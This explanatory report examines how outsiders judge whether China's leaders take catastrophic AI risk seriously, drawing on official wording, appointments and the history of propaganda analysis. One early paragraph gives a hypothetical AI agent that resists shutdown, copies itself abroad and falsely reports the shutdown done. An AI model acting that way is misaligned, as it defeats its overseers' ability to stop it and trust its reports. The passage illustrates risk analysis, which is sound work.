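# How outsiders judge whether China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously

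## What can outsiders see of what China's leaders think?

The leaders of the Chinese Communist Party make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in closed meetings. Foreign governments, researchers and companies have to infer how those leaders view the technology's worst dangers from what the Party and the state make public, including official wording, appointments, regulations and diplomacy. People have long studied Chinese elite politics this way, a practice known as Pekingology (the Soviet equivalent is Kremlinology). In recent years they have also used it to judge whether China's leaders believe that humans could lose control of AI systems, and whether they would make sacrifices to address that risk.

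### Who the leadership is

China is a party-state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the Party makes decisions, the government carries them out, and the Party's leader outranks the government's at every level down to the small town. Xi Jinping, the top leader, has been General Secretary of the Party since 2012 and also chairs the Central Military Commission, which oversees the armed forces. The Central Committee, with 205 full members, is formally the Party's highest institution, but it may meet only once a year, in a session called a plenum. In March 2026, twenty-three of its members made up the Political Bureau, or Politburo. Seven of those sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. Li Qiang, the Party's number two, is Premier. He heads the State Council, which is the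 cabinet, and oversees the government bureaucracy.

The Politburo's membership changes. In September 2026 the Party expelled Zhang Youxia, a general who had sat on the Politburo, and in October a plenum promoted another general, Zhang Shengmin, to it (Wu 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*).

"The leadership" here means Xi, the Politburo and its Standing Committee. It excludes ministries, scientific advisers, companies and newspapers, however well connected, and it is easy to mistake a vice-minister's speech for Xi's opinion. Even the bodies closest to Xi are an imperfect guide to his views. According to the Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, central commissions and leading groups carry out much of what is decided at high levels. Xi typically chairs them but does not always micromanage them, so a document from one may reflect hours of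 his attention or almost none.

### What comes out and what stays in

Outsiders can see quite a lot of official material. The Party publishes Xi's speeches, the decisions and communiques of plenums, and readouts, short official summaries of closed meetings. Some readouts cover study sessions, where the Politburo hears a lecture from an expert. The *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, prints commentaries, and other state outlets print many more, less authoritative ones. Ministries issue rules, ministers publish signed essays in journals, and diplomats answer questions and sign declarations. The Party also announces who has gained or lost a post.

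China's leaders do not publish the records a historian would ask for first: the minutes of Politburo meetings, the briefing papers that ministries and advisers send up, the intelligence services' assessments (of American AI laboratories, for example), and any record of who disagreed with whom. Zhang Youxia's expulsion shows how little they disclose. The English report by Xinhua, the state news agency, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), is three sentences long. It says that Zhang and a second general, Liu Zhenli, were expelled from the Party and the military for "serious discipline and law violations", and that the Politburo approved reports on their cases "after deliberation". It does not say what the two men had done or what anyone said in the deliberation.

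Plenums produce longer texts, but these reveal little more about the discussion. The October 2026 session lasted four days and brought together 162 full members. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) uses the phrase "It was unanimously agreed" to introduce long lists of achievements, and an outsider cannot tell whether anybody argued.

Outsiders often resort to guesswork about China's leaders. Stefan Messingschlager, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that elite politics has become more opaque under Xi even as public information about China has grown. He cites the unfounded rumour of a military coup against Xi that exile groups and sensationalist media spread in late 2022, and the disappearance from view of the foreign minister, Qin Gang, in 2023, which even the best-informed analysts could not definitively explain.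 Outsiders are also unsure how the leadership views developments in AI. In May 2026 a specialist interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* discussed Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with a striking ability to find security holes in software. "We don't yet know how the party has actually taken Mythos on board," said the specialist, who had heard different things from different people.

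Published wording can also differ for reasons unrelated to belief. In September 2026 Xi and the US President, Donald Trump, agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes the difference to Trump's dislike of the term "AI", which he had proposed replacing with "Super Intelligence". Someone who read the American announcement the way Pekingologists read Chinese ones might otherwise conclude that the Americans were thinking about machines smarter than humans and that the Chinese had removed the idea.

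### The dangers in question

Loss of control (in Chinese, *shikong*) is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and the agent has picked up a tendency in training to keep its task going no matter what. The engineers decide to shut it down. The agent sees this in their messages, copies itself to rented machines abroad, and falsely reports that the shutdown is complete. From then on nobody directs it, and nobody can find all the copies. The result could be an expensive nuisance or something far worse, depending on how capable the system is and what it does next.

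Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through loss of control or through misuse. An example of misuse would be a small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the expertise, and uses an AI model that guides it step by step to a working pathogen. The model would be obeying its users throughout, so nobody would have lost control of it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, singles out two abilities that could lead to such harm, discovering new pathogens and deliberately evading a human operator. He thinks it would be especially valuable for the two countries to share methods of testing for them. Scientists disagree about how likely such disasters are and how soon they might come.

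Most Chinese AI regulation has targeted things other than catastrophic risk. The first two sets of rules, from the Party's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, covered recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and deepfakes (January 2023). Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the Party worried that personalised feeds would displace the officially approved top stories and that people would mistake fabricated video for real footage. One provision required platforms to transmit "positive energy", which proved too vague to enforce. The regulator's first draft of rules for chatbots, in April 2023, required all training data and output to be true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected that this was unworkable, and the July 2023 version was milder.

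The early rules required companies to carry out what could fairly be translated as "safety evaluations". But Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that their purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A model could pass such an evaluation and still be able to help someone build a pathogen.

The scope has widened since then. Regulators have added strict rules for companion chatbots and begun work on safeguards for AI agents. Concordia AI, a research group, finds that concern in China has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to a September 2026 column in *Jewish World Review*. But the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group, argues in its newsletter *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026) that a Chinese developer usually has less to fear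 from some future capability threshold than from breaking the rules on political content, which can put the whole business at risk.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials discuss all of these dangers using one word, *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so the same phrase can refer to accidents or to enemies. For example, one of the set phrases (*tifa*) that officials repeat word for word, used by senior leaders for years, can be translated as "ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or, equally correctly, as "ensure AI is secure, reliable and controllable". The first version could mean that the system should not malfunction and that its operator should be able to switch it off. The second could mean that no foreign supplier should be able to cut China off and that the state should stay in control. In a 2024 article, Sheehan favours the second reading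 for the years before 2021, because the context pointed to national security and sovereign control. Where the context does not settle the matter, he and some other analysts write "safety/security".

The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and SCSP asks whose control that would be.

The ambiguity of *anquan* matters because readers can mistake a warning about one AI risk for a warning about another. Earlier that month Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, describing hostile forces that use synthetic audio, video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread fast and set off unrest. A foreign reader who heard only that China's security chief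 had warned about AI *anquan* might take the essay as evidence of concern about loss of control, but at least its opening is about political security.

### Four questions inside "seriously"

Whether the leaders "take it seriously" is really four questions, and they can have different answers.

1. Do the leaders know the argument? Someone would have to have explained to them why a capable system might escape human control.
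2. Do they believe it?
3. How do they rank it against economic growth and the rivalry with the United States?
4. Would they pay to reduce it, for example with slower releases or outside inspection of their best laboratories?

China's leaders may take catastrophic AI risk seriously and still rank it below other concerns. Policy advisers in China often quote an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (*anquan*). The State Council's "AI+" programme aims for new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Other worries about AI also compete for leaders' attention. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of mass unemployment has spread from the public to the policy community and, "as best as we can tell", to high-level officials. Sheehan follows these documents for a living and still hedges about what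 those officials think.

An invented case shows why the first two answers may not predict the fourth. A Politburo member has heard the argument about loss of control, accepts it, and puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next twenty years at 10%. The member also thinks that most of the danger comes from American companies, so that if China alone slowed down, the chance would drop only to 9%. The member is nearly certain that slowing down alone would make China fall behind in the technology that decides economic and military strength, and so argues against it while still believing in the danger. If the Americans could be relied on to slow down too, the chance might fall to 4%, and the same person might argue for slowing down.

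Some American officials reason similarly in public. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, as Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Bessent has also said it is important to stay ahead of China.

Beijing's behaviour in September 2026 would fit the invented Politburo member. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". Chen's essay appeared the same weekend, and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the warning and the refusal together. But the refusal would fit a complete disbeliever just as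 well. It may not even have been about slowing down, since Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official pushback dealt overwhelmingly with how Amodei and others talk about China. In the wider technical and policy community they found more scepticism than rejection. Some influential members of that community, who may well influence the leaders but are not leaders themselves, told them of growing concern about frontier risks.

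Rules that burden AI companies don't prove that China's leaders take catastrophic risk seriously either. China already requires companies to register and test their models, but it built that system largely to protect its control over information.

### Why other governments want to know

The answers help another government judge whether an agreement with China is feasible and whether China would match any restraint. According to Singer, when American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that more dialogue will not change Beijing's outlook, and that an effective safety agreement will not be possible while China thinks it can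 catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking the terms. If that is right, the fourth question matters far more than the first two.

Sheehan's 2026 commentary also treats binding agreements as unlikely for now, but draws a different lesson, that each country should reduce the risks for its own reasons and the two should talk enough for each to see what the other is doing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes up this "parallel" approach, under which neither side makes its testing or restraint conditional on the other's. The approach doesn't require trust, but it does require Chinese leaders to believe in the danger themselves, which makes the second question important again.

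It is harder to judge whether China's leaders would accept restraint. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium on AI development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported his remark in the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. Sheehan expects leaders in both capitals who have no information about the other side's safeguards to assume that their rival has given up on safety in order to win. A government that wrongly assumes this about China may pass up restraint that China would have matched, while one that trusts China too much may end up slowing down alone.

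## How often has official media wording revealed what a closed regime intended?

Most of what outsiders can see of China's leadership is text. The oldest way to use it is propaganda analysis, which infers a regime's intentions, expectations or worries from what its controlled media publish and leave out. American and British analysts did this with German and Japanese radio in the Second World War, and their successors did it with the Soviet and Chinese press. They had some striking successes in working out what a government was doing or about to do, but they have a much weaker record on what leaders privately believed. The best-known figure for their accuracy is probably too high.

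### From a changed word to an inference

The American effort began in 1941 in an office later named the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). Its organiser, Harold Graves, did not know how to begin. Someone told him that a scientific approach meant classifying and counting, according to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo by an FBIS analyst who had spent two years studying her own trade. His staff did so, and before long they could see patterns without counting.

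If a newspaper in a closed state had described the country's grain reserves as "ample" for ten years, and one morning called them "basically ample", what could a foreign analyst infer from the extra word?

Analysts first need to establish whose words they are reading. Hans Speier, a German refugee who ran the wartime section on Germany, required his staff to sort commentary by its level of authority, and later analysts kept the rule. In China the leaders' own speeches and the Central Committee's documents rank highest. Editorials in the *People's Daily* come next, then articles by an unnamed "commentator", and far below them ordinary reports and the *Global Times*. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) draws on the account of a man who edited commentaries at the *People's Daily* from 1985 to 1989. Top officials assigned subjects, the paper sent them drafts to revise and approve, and the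 most important editorials needed the General Secretary's consent. The phrase "basically ample" would therefore deserve close study in an editorial, but perhaps none in a farm reporter's column.

The ranking isn't foolproof. In 1956 the editor-in-chief, Deng Tuo, with support from some reform-minded officials, ran an editorial that implicitly rebuked Mao Zedong's policies. A foreigner who took it for Mao's opinion would have believed the opposite of what Mao thought.

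The next step is to find out what the usual wording is. FBIS kept files of leaders' statements and recurring themes so that analysts could check whether a phrase was new. By 1988, some of these files went back forty years or more. "Basically ample" would be a real departure if nobody had printed it in ten years, but it would mean nothing if it appeared every spring before the harvest.

Real departures can be just as slight. In *The Art of China Watching*, a wry mid-1970s article for CIA readers, Solin recalls that the Chinese press used to exhort everyone to learn from the army. Then writers began to add that the army must learn from the people, a sign that the army was falling out of favour. A phrase can also stay the same while its meaning changes. The "three-in-one combination", a formula for staffing local government, at first meant experienced officials, soldiers and ordinary workers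 or peasants. It came to mean old, middle-aged and young officials. An analyst who missed the change would have kept believing that the leaders wanted soldiers in local government.

The analyst then asks who the intended readers are. The editors might be writing for shoppers, granary officials or foreign grain dealers, and the phrase would serve a different purpose for each audience. Myron Rush, an FBIS analyst who later published a book on the subject, argued that the Soviet elite used the press to send messages to lower officials in language that no one else fully understood.

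Finally, the analyst lists everything that could have produced the change. The CIA memo gives four explanations for a departure from an established theme: a new policy, a dispute over policy, a reaction to new circumstances, or new propaganda tactics. Perhaps the state has decided to sell some of its grain, or two leaders disagree about imports, or the harvest was poor, or the leaders only want households to waste less. The change could also be an editor's mistake, although Solin's rule of thumb was that the Chinese don't say things in their propaganda by accident.

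Alexander George, another wartime analyst, set out the underlying reasoning as a chain. Circumstances shape leaders' estimates and expectations, which shape their policy. The policy sets the goal of the propaganda, and the goal determines the techniques and finally the text. The analyst sees only the text and infers the earlier steps from it.

Official media can reveal a government's intentions even when the government knows that foreigners are listening. *Propanal* (Terrazas 2021), a US Army officer's thesis on the history of the method, quotes George's explanation that "propaganda is inescapably related to real policies". A government can mislead people on particulars, but it will have trouble motivating them with messages unconnected to what it is doing.

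Graves gave Congress an everyday example of this kind of inference in 1944. If a boy who has been in a fight is asked who won and answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, everyone knows he lost. German broadcasts about Allied atrocities could indicate a military setback in much the same way. But the congressmen were less familiar with German radio than with small boys, so the second inference would have looked weak to them without a list of earlier cases.

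### The test against captured files

Closed regimes rarely hand over their records, so most inferences about them stay unchecked. Germany was an exception because the Allies captured large quantities of its documents. George compared these documents, especially the diaries of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, with what the American analysts had inferred during the war. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), he concluded that 81% of the inferences had been accurate.

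The 1988 memo repeats that figure without an important qualification. According to the CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the percentage covers only the inferences that George could score. As a hypothetical example, suppose the analysts drew 100 inferences and the documents settled 60 of them. A success rate of 81% would mean that about 49 of those 60 were correct. The success rate for all 100 would then be about 49% if the other 40 were all wrong and 89% if they were all correct.

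George's figure of 81% is probably too high for the method as a whole, because the inferences he could not score seem likely to have included more of the hard and vague ones. Goebbels's diaries should be good evidence of what the propaganda was for, since he directed it, but weaker evidence of what Hitler expected or the generals feared. Vague inferences are also difficult to score, because hardly any document could refute a finding that the Nazi leadership was "uneasy". The figure also needs a baseline, since an analyst who wrote every week that German policy had not changed would have been right most weeks. George may also have been biased, since he was scoring the work of his own former office.

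His twenty case studies may be more useful than the percentage. In the most impressive one, the British did the good work. Goebbels was promising the German public terrible retaliation for Allied air raids, and many people in Britain thought he was bluffing. *The Enemy*, a wartime news item in Time, mentions two London papers that treated the threat as pure propaganda.

The British analysts assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead his own people about an increase in German power, so they concluded that some sort of new weapon really existed. They also assumed he would be careful not to promise retaliation too far ahead of the day he could deliver it, and gave him three months at most. This allowed them to estimate in 1943 when the Germans expected to have the weapon ready.

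The first V-1 flying bombs hit London in June 1944, later than a three-month limit would suggest. But the analysts were inferring what the Germans expected, and the Germans could be wrong too. The analysts were right that the weapon existed. The Americans, working on the same propaganda, did less well.

The American analysts failed over North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942, for a simpler reason. Unlike the British, they had not been briefed to look for signs of Nazi concern about the region, so they kept searching for German attitudes to a second front across the Channel or elsewhere in northern Europe. They may still have read the broadcasts competently.

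George also discusses the possibility that an enemy will skip preparatory propaganda, which would leave analysts without warning. That makes silence hard to interpret. US Army monitors listened for signs that the Germans expected an Allied landing in Italy and heard none. Terrazas reports that resistance was light, but he doesn't treat the silence as proof that the Germans weren't expecting the landing. The monitors might also have heard nothing if the German command had expected it and wanted to hide that.

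Many China watchers misread the silence of the Beijing press in July 1973. They had received a report that the Party was preparing a congress, which did meet in August, but they were inclined to reject the report, partly because the Party's anniversary had just passed without a major article. The leaders also seemed too divided to hold a congress.

### Predictions made before the event, and after it

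FBIS issued its first analytic report on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, the analysts had noticed that Radio Tokyo was growing more defiant and hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was not appealing for peace. They judged Japan's hostility correctly, but the passage Mercado quotes gives no time or place for an attack, so it falls short of a forecast.

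Korea provides a better example. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops had entered the country, other American intelligence offices were reporting 18,000 Chinese "volunteers". FBIS analysts inferred that there were at least 100,000, and possibly many times more. Terrazas writes that their only evidence was a very unusual Chinese Communist propaganda campaign, and that their estimate was fairly accurate. Presumably a government would not mount such a campaign for a force of only 18,000. This inference deserves more credit than most because the analysts gave a number while other agencies were still reporting a very different one.

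Terrazas also lists weaker successes, identified only in hindsight. Internal reviews found that analysts could have predicted the communist bloc's break with Tito's Yugoslavia, potentially several weeks ahead, and perhaps the Berlin blockade. But a reviewer who already knows that Moscow broke with Tito knows which articles to reread, and doesn't have to account for all the alarming articles that came to nothing.

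The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence accepted conclusions about the nature and direction of the propaganda itself, but considered any inference beyond that "dangerous". The office did its own analysis and may have been protecting its own role. A RAND Corporation study took nearly the opposite view. It recommended keeping propaganda analysts apart from political analysts so that policymakers would have an independent source of evidence.

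The split between China and the Soviet Union was a much longer test for propaganda analysts. From the late 1950s the two countries were formally allies but increasingly at odds over doctrine and strategy, and for some years they mostly attacked each other through stand-ins. Chinese writers denounced Yugoslav "revisionists" and Soviet writers denounced Albanian "dogmatists". Each side largely meant the other, so anyone who took the named targets literally would have missed the quarrel.

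According to the CIA memo, FBIS analysts and colleagues who worked on foreign documents "played an important role in recognizing early signs" of the conflict. This is FBIS's own account of its achievements, and it gives no dates or count of false alarms. It is reasonable evidence that media analysts were among those who noticed the conflict early, but it gives little basis for judging how reliable they were.

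The memo also says that, in general, FBIS's readers so often found its evidence unpersuasive because they did not share the analysts' assumptions about context. That plausibly applied here, because a reader had to accept that "Yugoslavia" could mean Moscow before finding a split in the newspapers. An official who considered a break between the two communist powers implausible would have had little reason to accept that reading, and without it the articles contained no evidence of a split.

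The quarrel was easier to detect than most disagreements behind closed doors because both leaderships wanted other communist parties to take their side, so they had to let those parties know what the argument was about. A leader with a private worry has no such need to reveal it.

### When a warning was followed by war

Chinese threats are a good test of official wording because outsiders can see whether an attack follows. In 1971 the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" to the United States over an alleged intrusion into Chinese airspace. It had been issuing these warnings since 1958, at a rate of about three a month. China had not retaliated after any of the first 495, so an analyst who read "serious warning" as a threat of retaliation would have been wrong each time, and could safely assume that China would not retaliate after this one either. The ministry may have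 issued the warnings to put its objections on record.

In December 1978, FBIS staff checked their files and found that Chinese warnings to Vietnam now contained threatening statements that Beijing had not used since its attack on India in 1962. China invaded Vietnam two months later.

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helps compare the two cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nothing else is known, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the 496th warning that is 1/497, or 0.2%. For the warnings to Vietnam, with a single precedent that ended in war, it is 2/3. An analyst with only the files could therefore have been nearly certain that nothing would follow the 496th warning, but had reason to take the threat to Vietnam very seriously while allowing a fair chance that nothing would happen. In practice, an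 analyst in 1978 would also have had other evidence, such as troop movements, and would have adjusted the 2/3 estimate to reflect it.

The comparison also shows that a good file has to record how often officials used a phrase before a war, how often they used it when no war followed, and how often they went to war without using it. Even the Vietnam case is a little less solid than it looks. The memo says it was "not rash to anticipate" the invasion, which is weaker than saying that FBIS predicted it in writing. The memo's author was also making the case for FBIS's files, so she had reason to choose an example in which they worked.

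### A machine reads the *People's Daily*

Chan and Zhong tried to do without the analyst's intuition. Their Policy Change Index uses 1,910,989 articles, nearly everything the *People's Daily* published from its founding in May 1946 through March 2019. About 12% of the articles appeared on the front page. Chan and Zhong treat that placement as a sign of how much the Party cared about a subject, and they train an algorithm to predict which articles received it.

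The algorithm trains on five years of the newspaper at a time. It learns which kinds of article go on page one from the text of each article and from details such as the length of the headline, the day of the week and the number of articles in that day's paper. It then predicts which newer articles appeared on page one. If its predictions are about as accurate as they were in training, the editors' priorities probably haven't changed, and the index stays near zero. If they are much less accurate, or much more accurate, the index jumps.

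Suppose editors have put steel production on the front page and grain on page four for five years, and the algorithm has learned to place 85% of articles correctly. In the next quarter, grain starts to appear on page one and steel moves inside. The algorithm's accuracy drops to 65%, which Chan and Zhong would treat as a possible sign of a coming policy change. The drop doesn't show what changed, so somebody still has to read the misplaced articles to find out.

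The resulting series runs from 1951 to the first quarter of 2019. It picks up the start of the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and the economic reforms of 1978, as well as an acceleration of reform in 1993 and a slowdown in 2005. It often moves some months before the event.

The list is impressive, but every event on it had already happened when Chan and Zhong released the first version in October 2018. The algorithm learns from one five-year period at a time, so it doesn't depend on information about later events. Its designers did know about those events, though, and they took their list of important policy changes from the existing literature. The series covers more than 270 quarters in a country where policy changes often, so a generous reader could find a plausible event within months of almost any spike. A proper count of false alarms would require deciding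 in advance how high the index must rise, how soon a change must follow and what counts as a change, and then waiting to see what happens. Chan and Zhong acknowledge that the index may pick up changes unrelated to policy. It may also miss policies that the government does not want to publicise in advance.

Chan and Zhong's account of 1978 shows that such signs are much easier to read afterwards. In February 1977 the *People's Daily* printed a pledge to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. In May 1978 it published an article whose title called practice the sole criterion of truth, which implied that Mao's instructions were not. Chan and Zhong conclude that the change effectively foretold Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Yet the two texts came from rival camps that were still fighting over the Party's direction, so a reader in May 1978 could see that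 the reformers had gained access to the newspaper but could only guess whether they would prevail.

All of this assumes that the leaders still control what the newspaper prints. Chan and Zhong argue that they do, and that the *People's Daily* remained the most tightly controlled and least commercial of China's papers while much of the press began to compete for readers. The 1988 memo shows FBIS facing the opposite situation in the Soviet Union, where the press under Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to carry real disagreement and an unusual article no longer had to mean that anything had changed at the top. Chinese scientists and companies now argue about AI with some freedom, so the same caution applies to what they publish. An index like this one could show that AI had reached the front page of the *People's Daily*, but not whether the leaders found it promising or frightening.

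### Why plans are easier to read than beliefs

The clearest successes, in Korea and over the V-weapons, concern actions a government was already taking or preparing. Leaders in that position usually need other people to do something, or at least to brace themselves, so they have to tell them something. Analysts also find out fairly soon whether they read the signs correctly, so they can learn from their mistakes.

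Official media wording revealed much less about Chinese politics in the 1970s. In 1974 the press waged a campaign against Confucius. China watchers recognised its importance sooner than many Chinese officials did and worked out that the historical figures stood for living leaders, but they could not agree on which ones. One article criticised Confucius for being fussy about how his meat was sliced, which probably meant a good deal to the few people who had dined with the real target. Solin writes that nobody outside ever learned who that was. Officials in China had to study the same articles without any explanation, and their guesses covered the whole leadership.

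Solin describes a similar puzzle about Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen heir, who reportedly died in 1971 while fleeing after a failed coup. While Lin was still in power, many provinces used the formula that Mao had founded the army and Lin commanded it. Others credited Mao with both. In hindsight the second version showed that Lin's authority was slipping, but Solin still could not tell whether the provincial leaders who used it disliked Lin themselves or were following instructions from his enemies in Beijing. In the same period the Party's official newspaper sometimes carried two opposing articles on the same subject in one issue, signed with pseudonyms, so readers could not tell from the signatures who held which view.

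George's chain suggests why motives and beliefs are so much harder to infer. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an analyst gets each backward step right 85% of the time, and that the steps are independent. Working back from the text to the technique and then to the propaganda goal takes two steps, so the analyst succeeds 72% of the time. Inferring the policy behind the goal adds a third step and lowers the success rate to 61%. Inferring what the leaders estimate and expect adds a fourth and lowers it to 52%. British analysts in 1943 did infer German expectations, because they had an unusually good idea of what Goebbels could safely promise. But that idea depended on a promise that his public would expect him to keep, and few statements about long-term risks put a government under that kind of pressure.

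If Xi decided to make Chinese companies slow down their most advanced AI work, ministries, provincial officials and the companies would have to be told. The wording of the most authoritative texts would probably change before the order or along with it, and outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing. But if the Politburo Standing Committee privately feared losing control of AI and planned to do nothing about it for now, it would have no need to say so in the *People's Daily*. It could also approve a sentence about keeping AI controllable without having that fear, since doing so would have no downside.

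## How much have personnel changes and public appearances revealed?

Leaders can hide their fears, but they can't run a country for long without telling people who is in charge of what. Even very secretive parties have to announce ministers, seat people at congresses and print lists of mourners at state funerals. Outsiders have studied this evidence for as long as they have studied editorials, and have often worked out who was rising and who was in trouble. They have been much worse at explaining why and at predicting what the winners would do.

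### Reading the line-up

The simplest clue is the order in which state newspapers list leaders. In a report of a funeral, for example, names normally appear in order of rank, so an official who moves from ninth place to fifth has probably gained standing. Seating plans and photographs can be read the same way. Solin thought listing order could be a reliable gauge in the 1970s, but the Party had found ways around it, often listing leaders in the Chinese equivalent of alphabetical order. It also stopped holding the holiday rallies at which the whole leadership stood before the crowd, and sent small groups of leaders to different parks instead.

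Absences are the other standard clue. If several important officials disappeared from view, they were often in a meeting, and if provincial chiefs were away from home too, it was probably a large one. In August 1973 the Party tried to mislead observers who relied on this rule by interrupting a secret congress so that national leaders could be seen at a table tennis match. On the same day a provincial leader gave a speech at home, thousands of miles from Beijing. He evidently missed the congress, which elected him to the Politburo anyway. In January 1975 another secret meeting made Deng Xiaoping a Party vice-chairman, but the press kept listing him as an ordinary Politburo member until the Party was ready to announce the appointment.

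Vacancies were sometimes easier to interpret. China had no official defence minister for more than three years after Lin Biao's death in 1971. Solin writes that it was "fairly obvious" that Ye Jianying, a veteran marshal, was doing the job, and the government formally appointed him in January 1975. This was a success for the China watchers, but a modest one, since Solin was writing after the appointment and cites no earlier forecast. Most Chinese people, including officials, could only guess wildly at who held which post until the press reported it.

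### Khrushchev's capital letter

The most famous success of this kind came from studying the Soviet Union. After Stalin's death in 1953, his successors claimed to rule collectively, and Nikita Khrushchev held the title of first secretary of the party. In May 1955 the party newspaper, *Pravda*, began capitalizing "First" in his title. In *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, Rush argues that this marked a rise in Khrushchev's authority, though he admits that the disproportion between the clue and the conclusion "could hardly be greater".

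Rush's method was better than the example makes it sound. In November 1955 Soviet newspapers published a telegram from a New Zealand official, Holyoake, who had mistakenly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title. Rush was more interested in the decision to print the mistake than in the mistake itself. He hypothesized that Khrushchev wanted Stalin's title and the powers that went with it. If so, Stalin's title had probably been a delicate subject since his death, and Khrushchev's even more so, so Rush checked how Soviet publications had treated both. He found that Stalin's obituaries had left the title out, that Soviet newspapers had not mentioned it in the two and a half years before the telegram, and that reference works disagreed on whether Stalin had kept the post until he died. He also found the capital letter. If the newspapers had treated both titles normally,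 the hypothesis would have lost credibility.

Khrushchev's authority did grow over the following months, and in March 1958 he became premier as well. Rush considered his predictions "largely substantiated", but he was judging his own work, and the article doesn't list the predictions, so readers can't count the misses. It is also unclear how much the letter added to what was already known. The CIA's *From the July Plenum (1955) to the 20th Party Congress* dates Khrushchev's position as "number one" to January 1955, four months before *Pravda* changed his title. The evidence was the defeat of the premier, Georgy Malenkov, which was obvious without close reading of the press.

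Rush added the claim that Khrushchev would not be content as first among equals, which was correct and worth knowing. A sceptical official at the end of 1955 could have replied that Khrushchev's colleagues showed him no special deference in front of Western visitors, and that Soviet propaganda praised collective leadership.

### What a shared home town is worth

Analysts also infer alliances from biographies. If two officials come from the same city, attended the same college or once worked in the same office, the senior one may be the junior one's patron. Shih, Liu and a colleague tested this idea on the Central Committee, using a feature of the Party's own reporting to rank its members. According to the literature review in *Job Diversity and Political Selection in China* (Rondo, 2025), officials with ties to Deng ranked about 14 percentiles higher at the 2002 congress, although Deng had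 been dead for five years. Protégés of Jiang Zemin, the departing leader, had no significant advantage.

A later study, *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2019), found that some ties to sitting Politburo members hurt Central Committee members' chances of joining them. Between 1956 and 2017, sharing a home town with a sitting member lowered the chance of selection by about 5 percentage points, and sharing a college lowered it by about 9. Sharing a workplace made no detectable difference.

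The result depends on whom you compare. Tsinghua University is China's most prestigious college and has produced more Politburo members than any other, so its graduates will look well connected even if they rise on ability. Fisman and colleagues therefore compared graduates of the same college with one another, and found a penalty for connections instead of the apparent benefit. They suggest that junior Politburo members block potential rivals within their own networks. But another recent study in Rondo's review found that factional ties bring a benefit of roughly 10 points. An analyst who learns that two officials went to the same college therefore can't be confident whether the connection helps or hurts.

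Under Xi, personal ties to him seem to matter much more than ties to the Politburo in general, but a shared posting is poor evidence of friendship. In *Who's Next?*, a forecast for the 2017 congress, Lee and Shih connected Xi with Hu Zejun, a senior prosecutor, because both had joined a commission on defence mobilisation in 2003. They also named Bayanqolu, a provincial Party secretary who had served under Xi in Zhejiang for four years. Neither got into the Politburo.

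Even real ties to Xi do not offer much protection. The Party has expelled both Miao Hua, an admiral who had worked closely with Xi since Xi's years in Fujian province, and Zhang Youxia, who many outsiders thought was Xi's closest ally in the military.

### Scoring the forecasts

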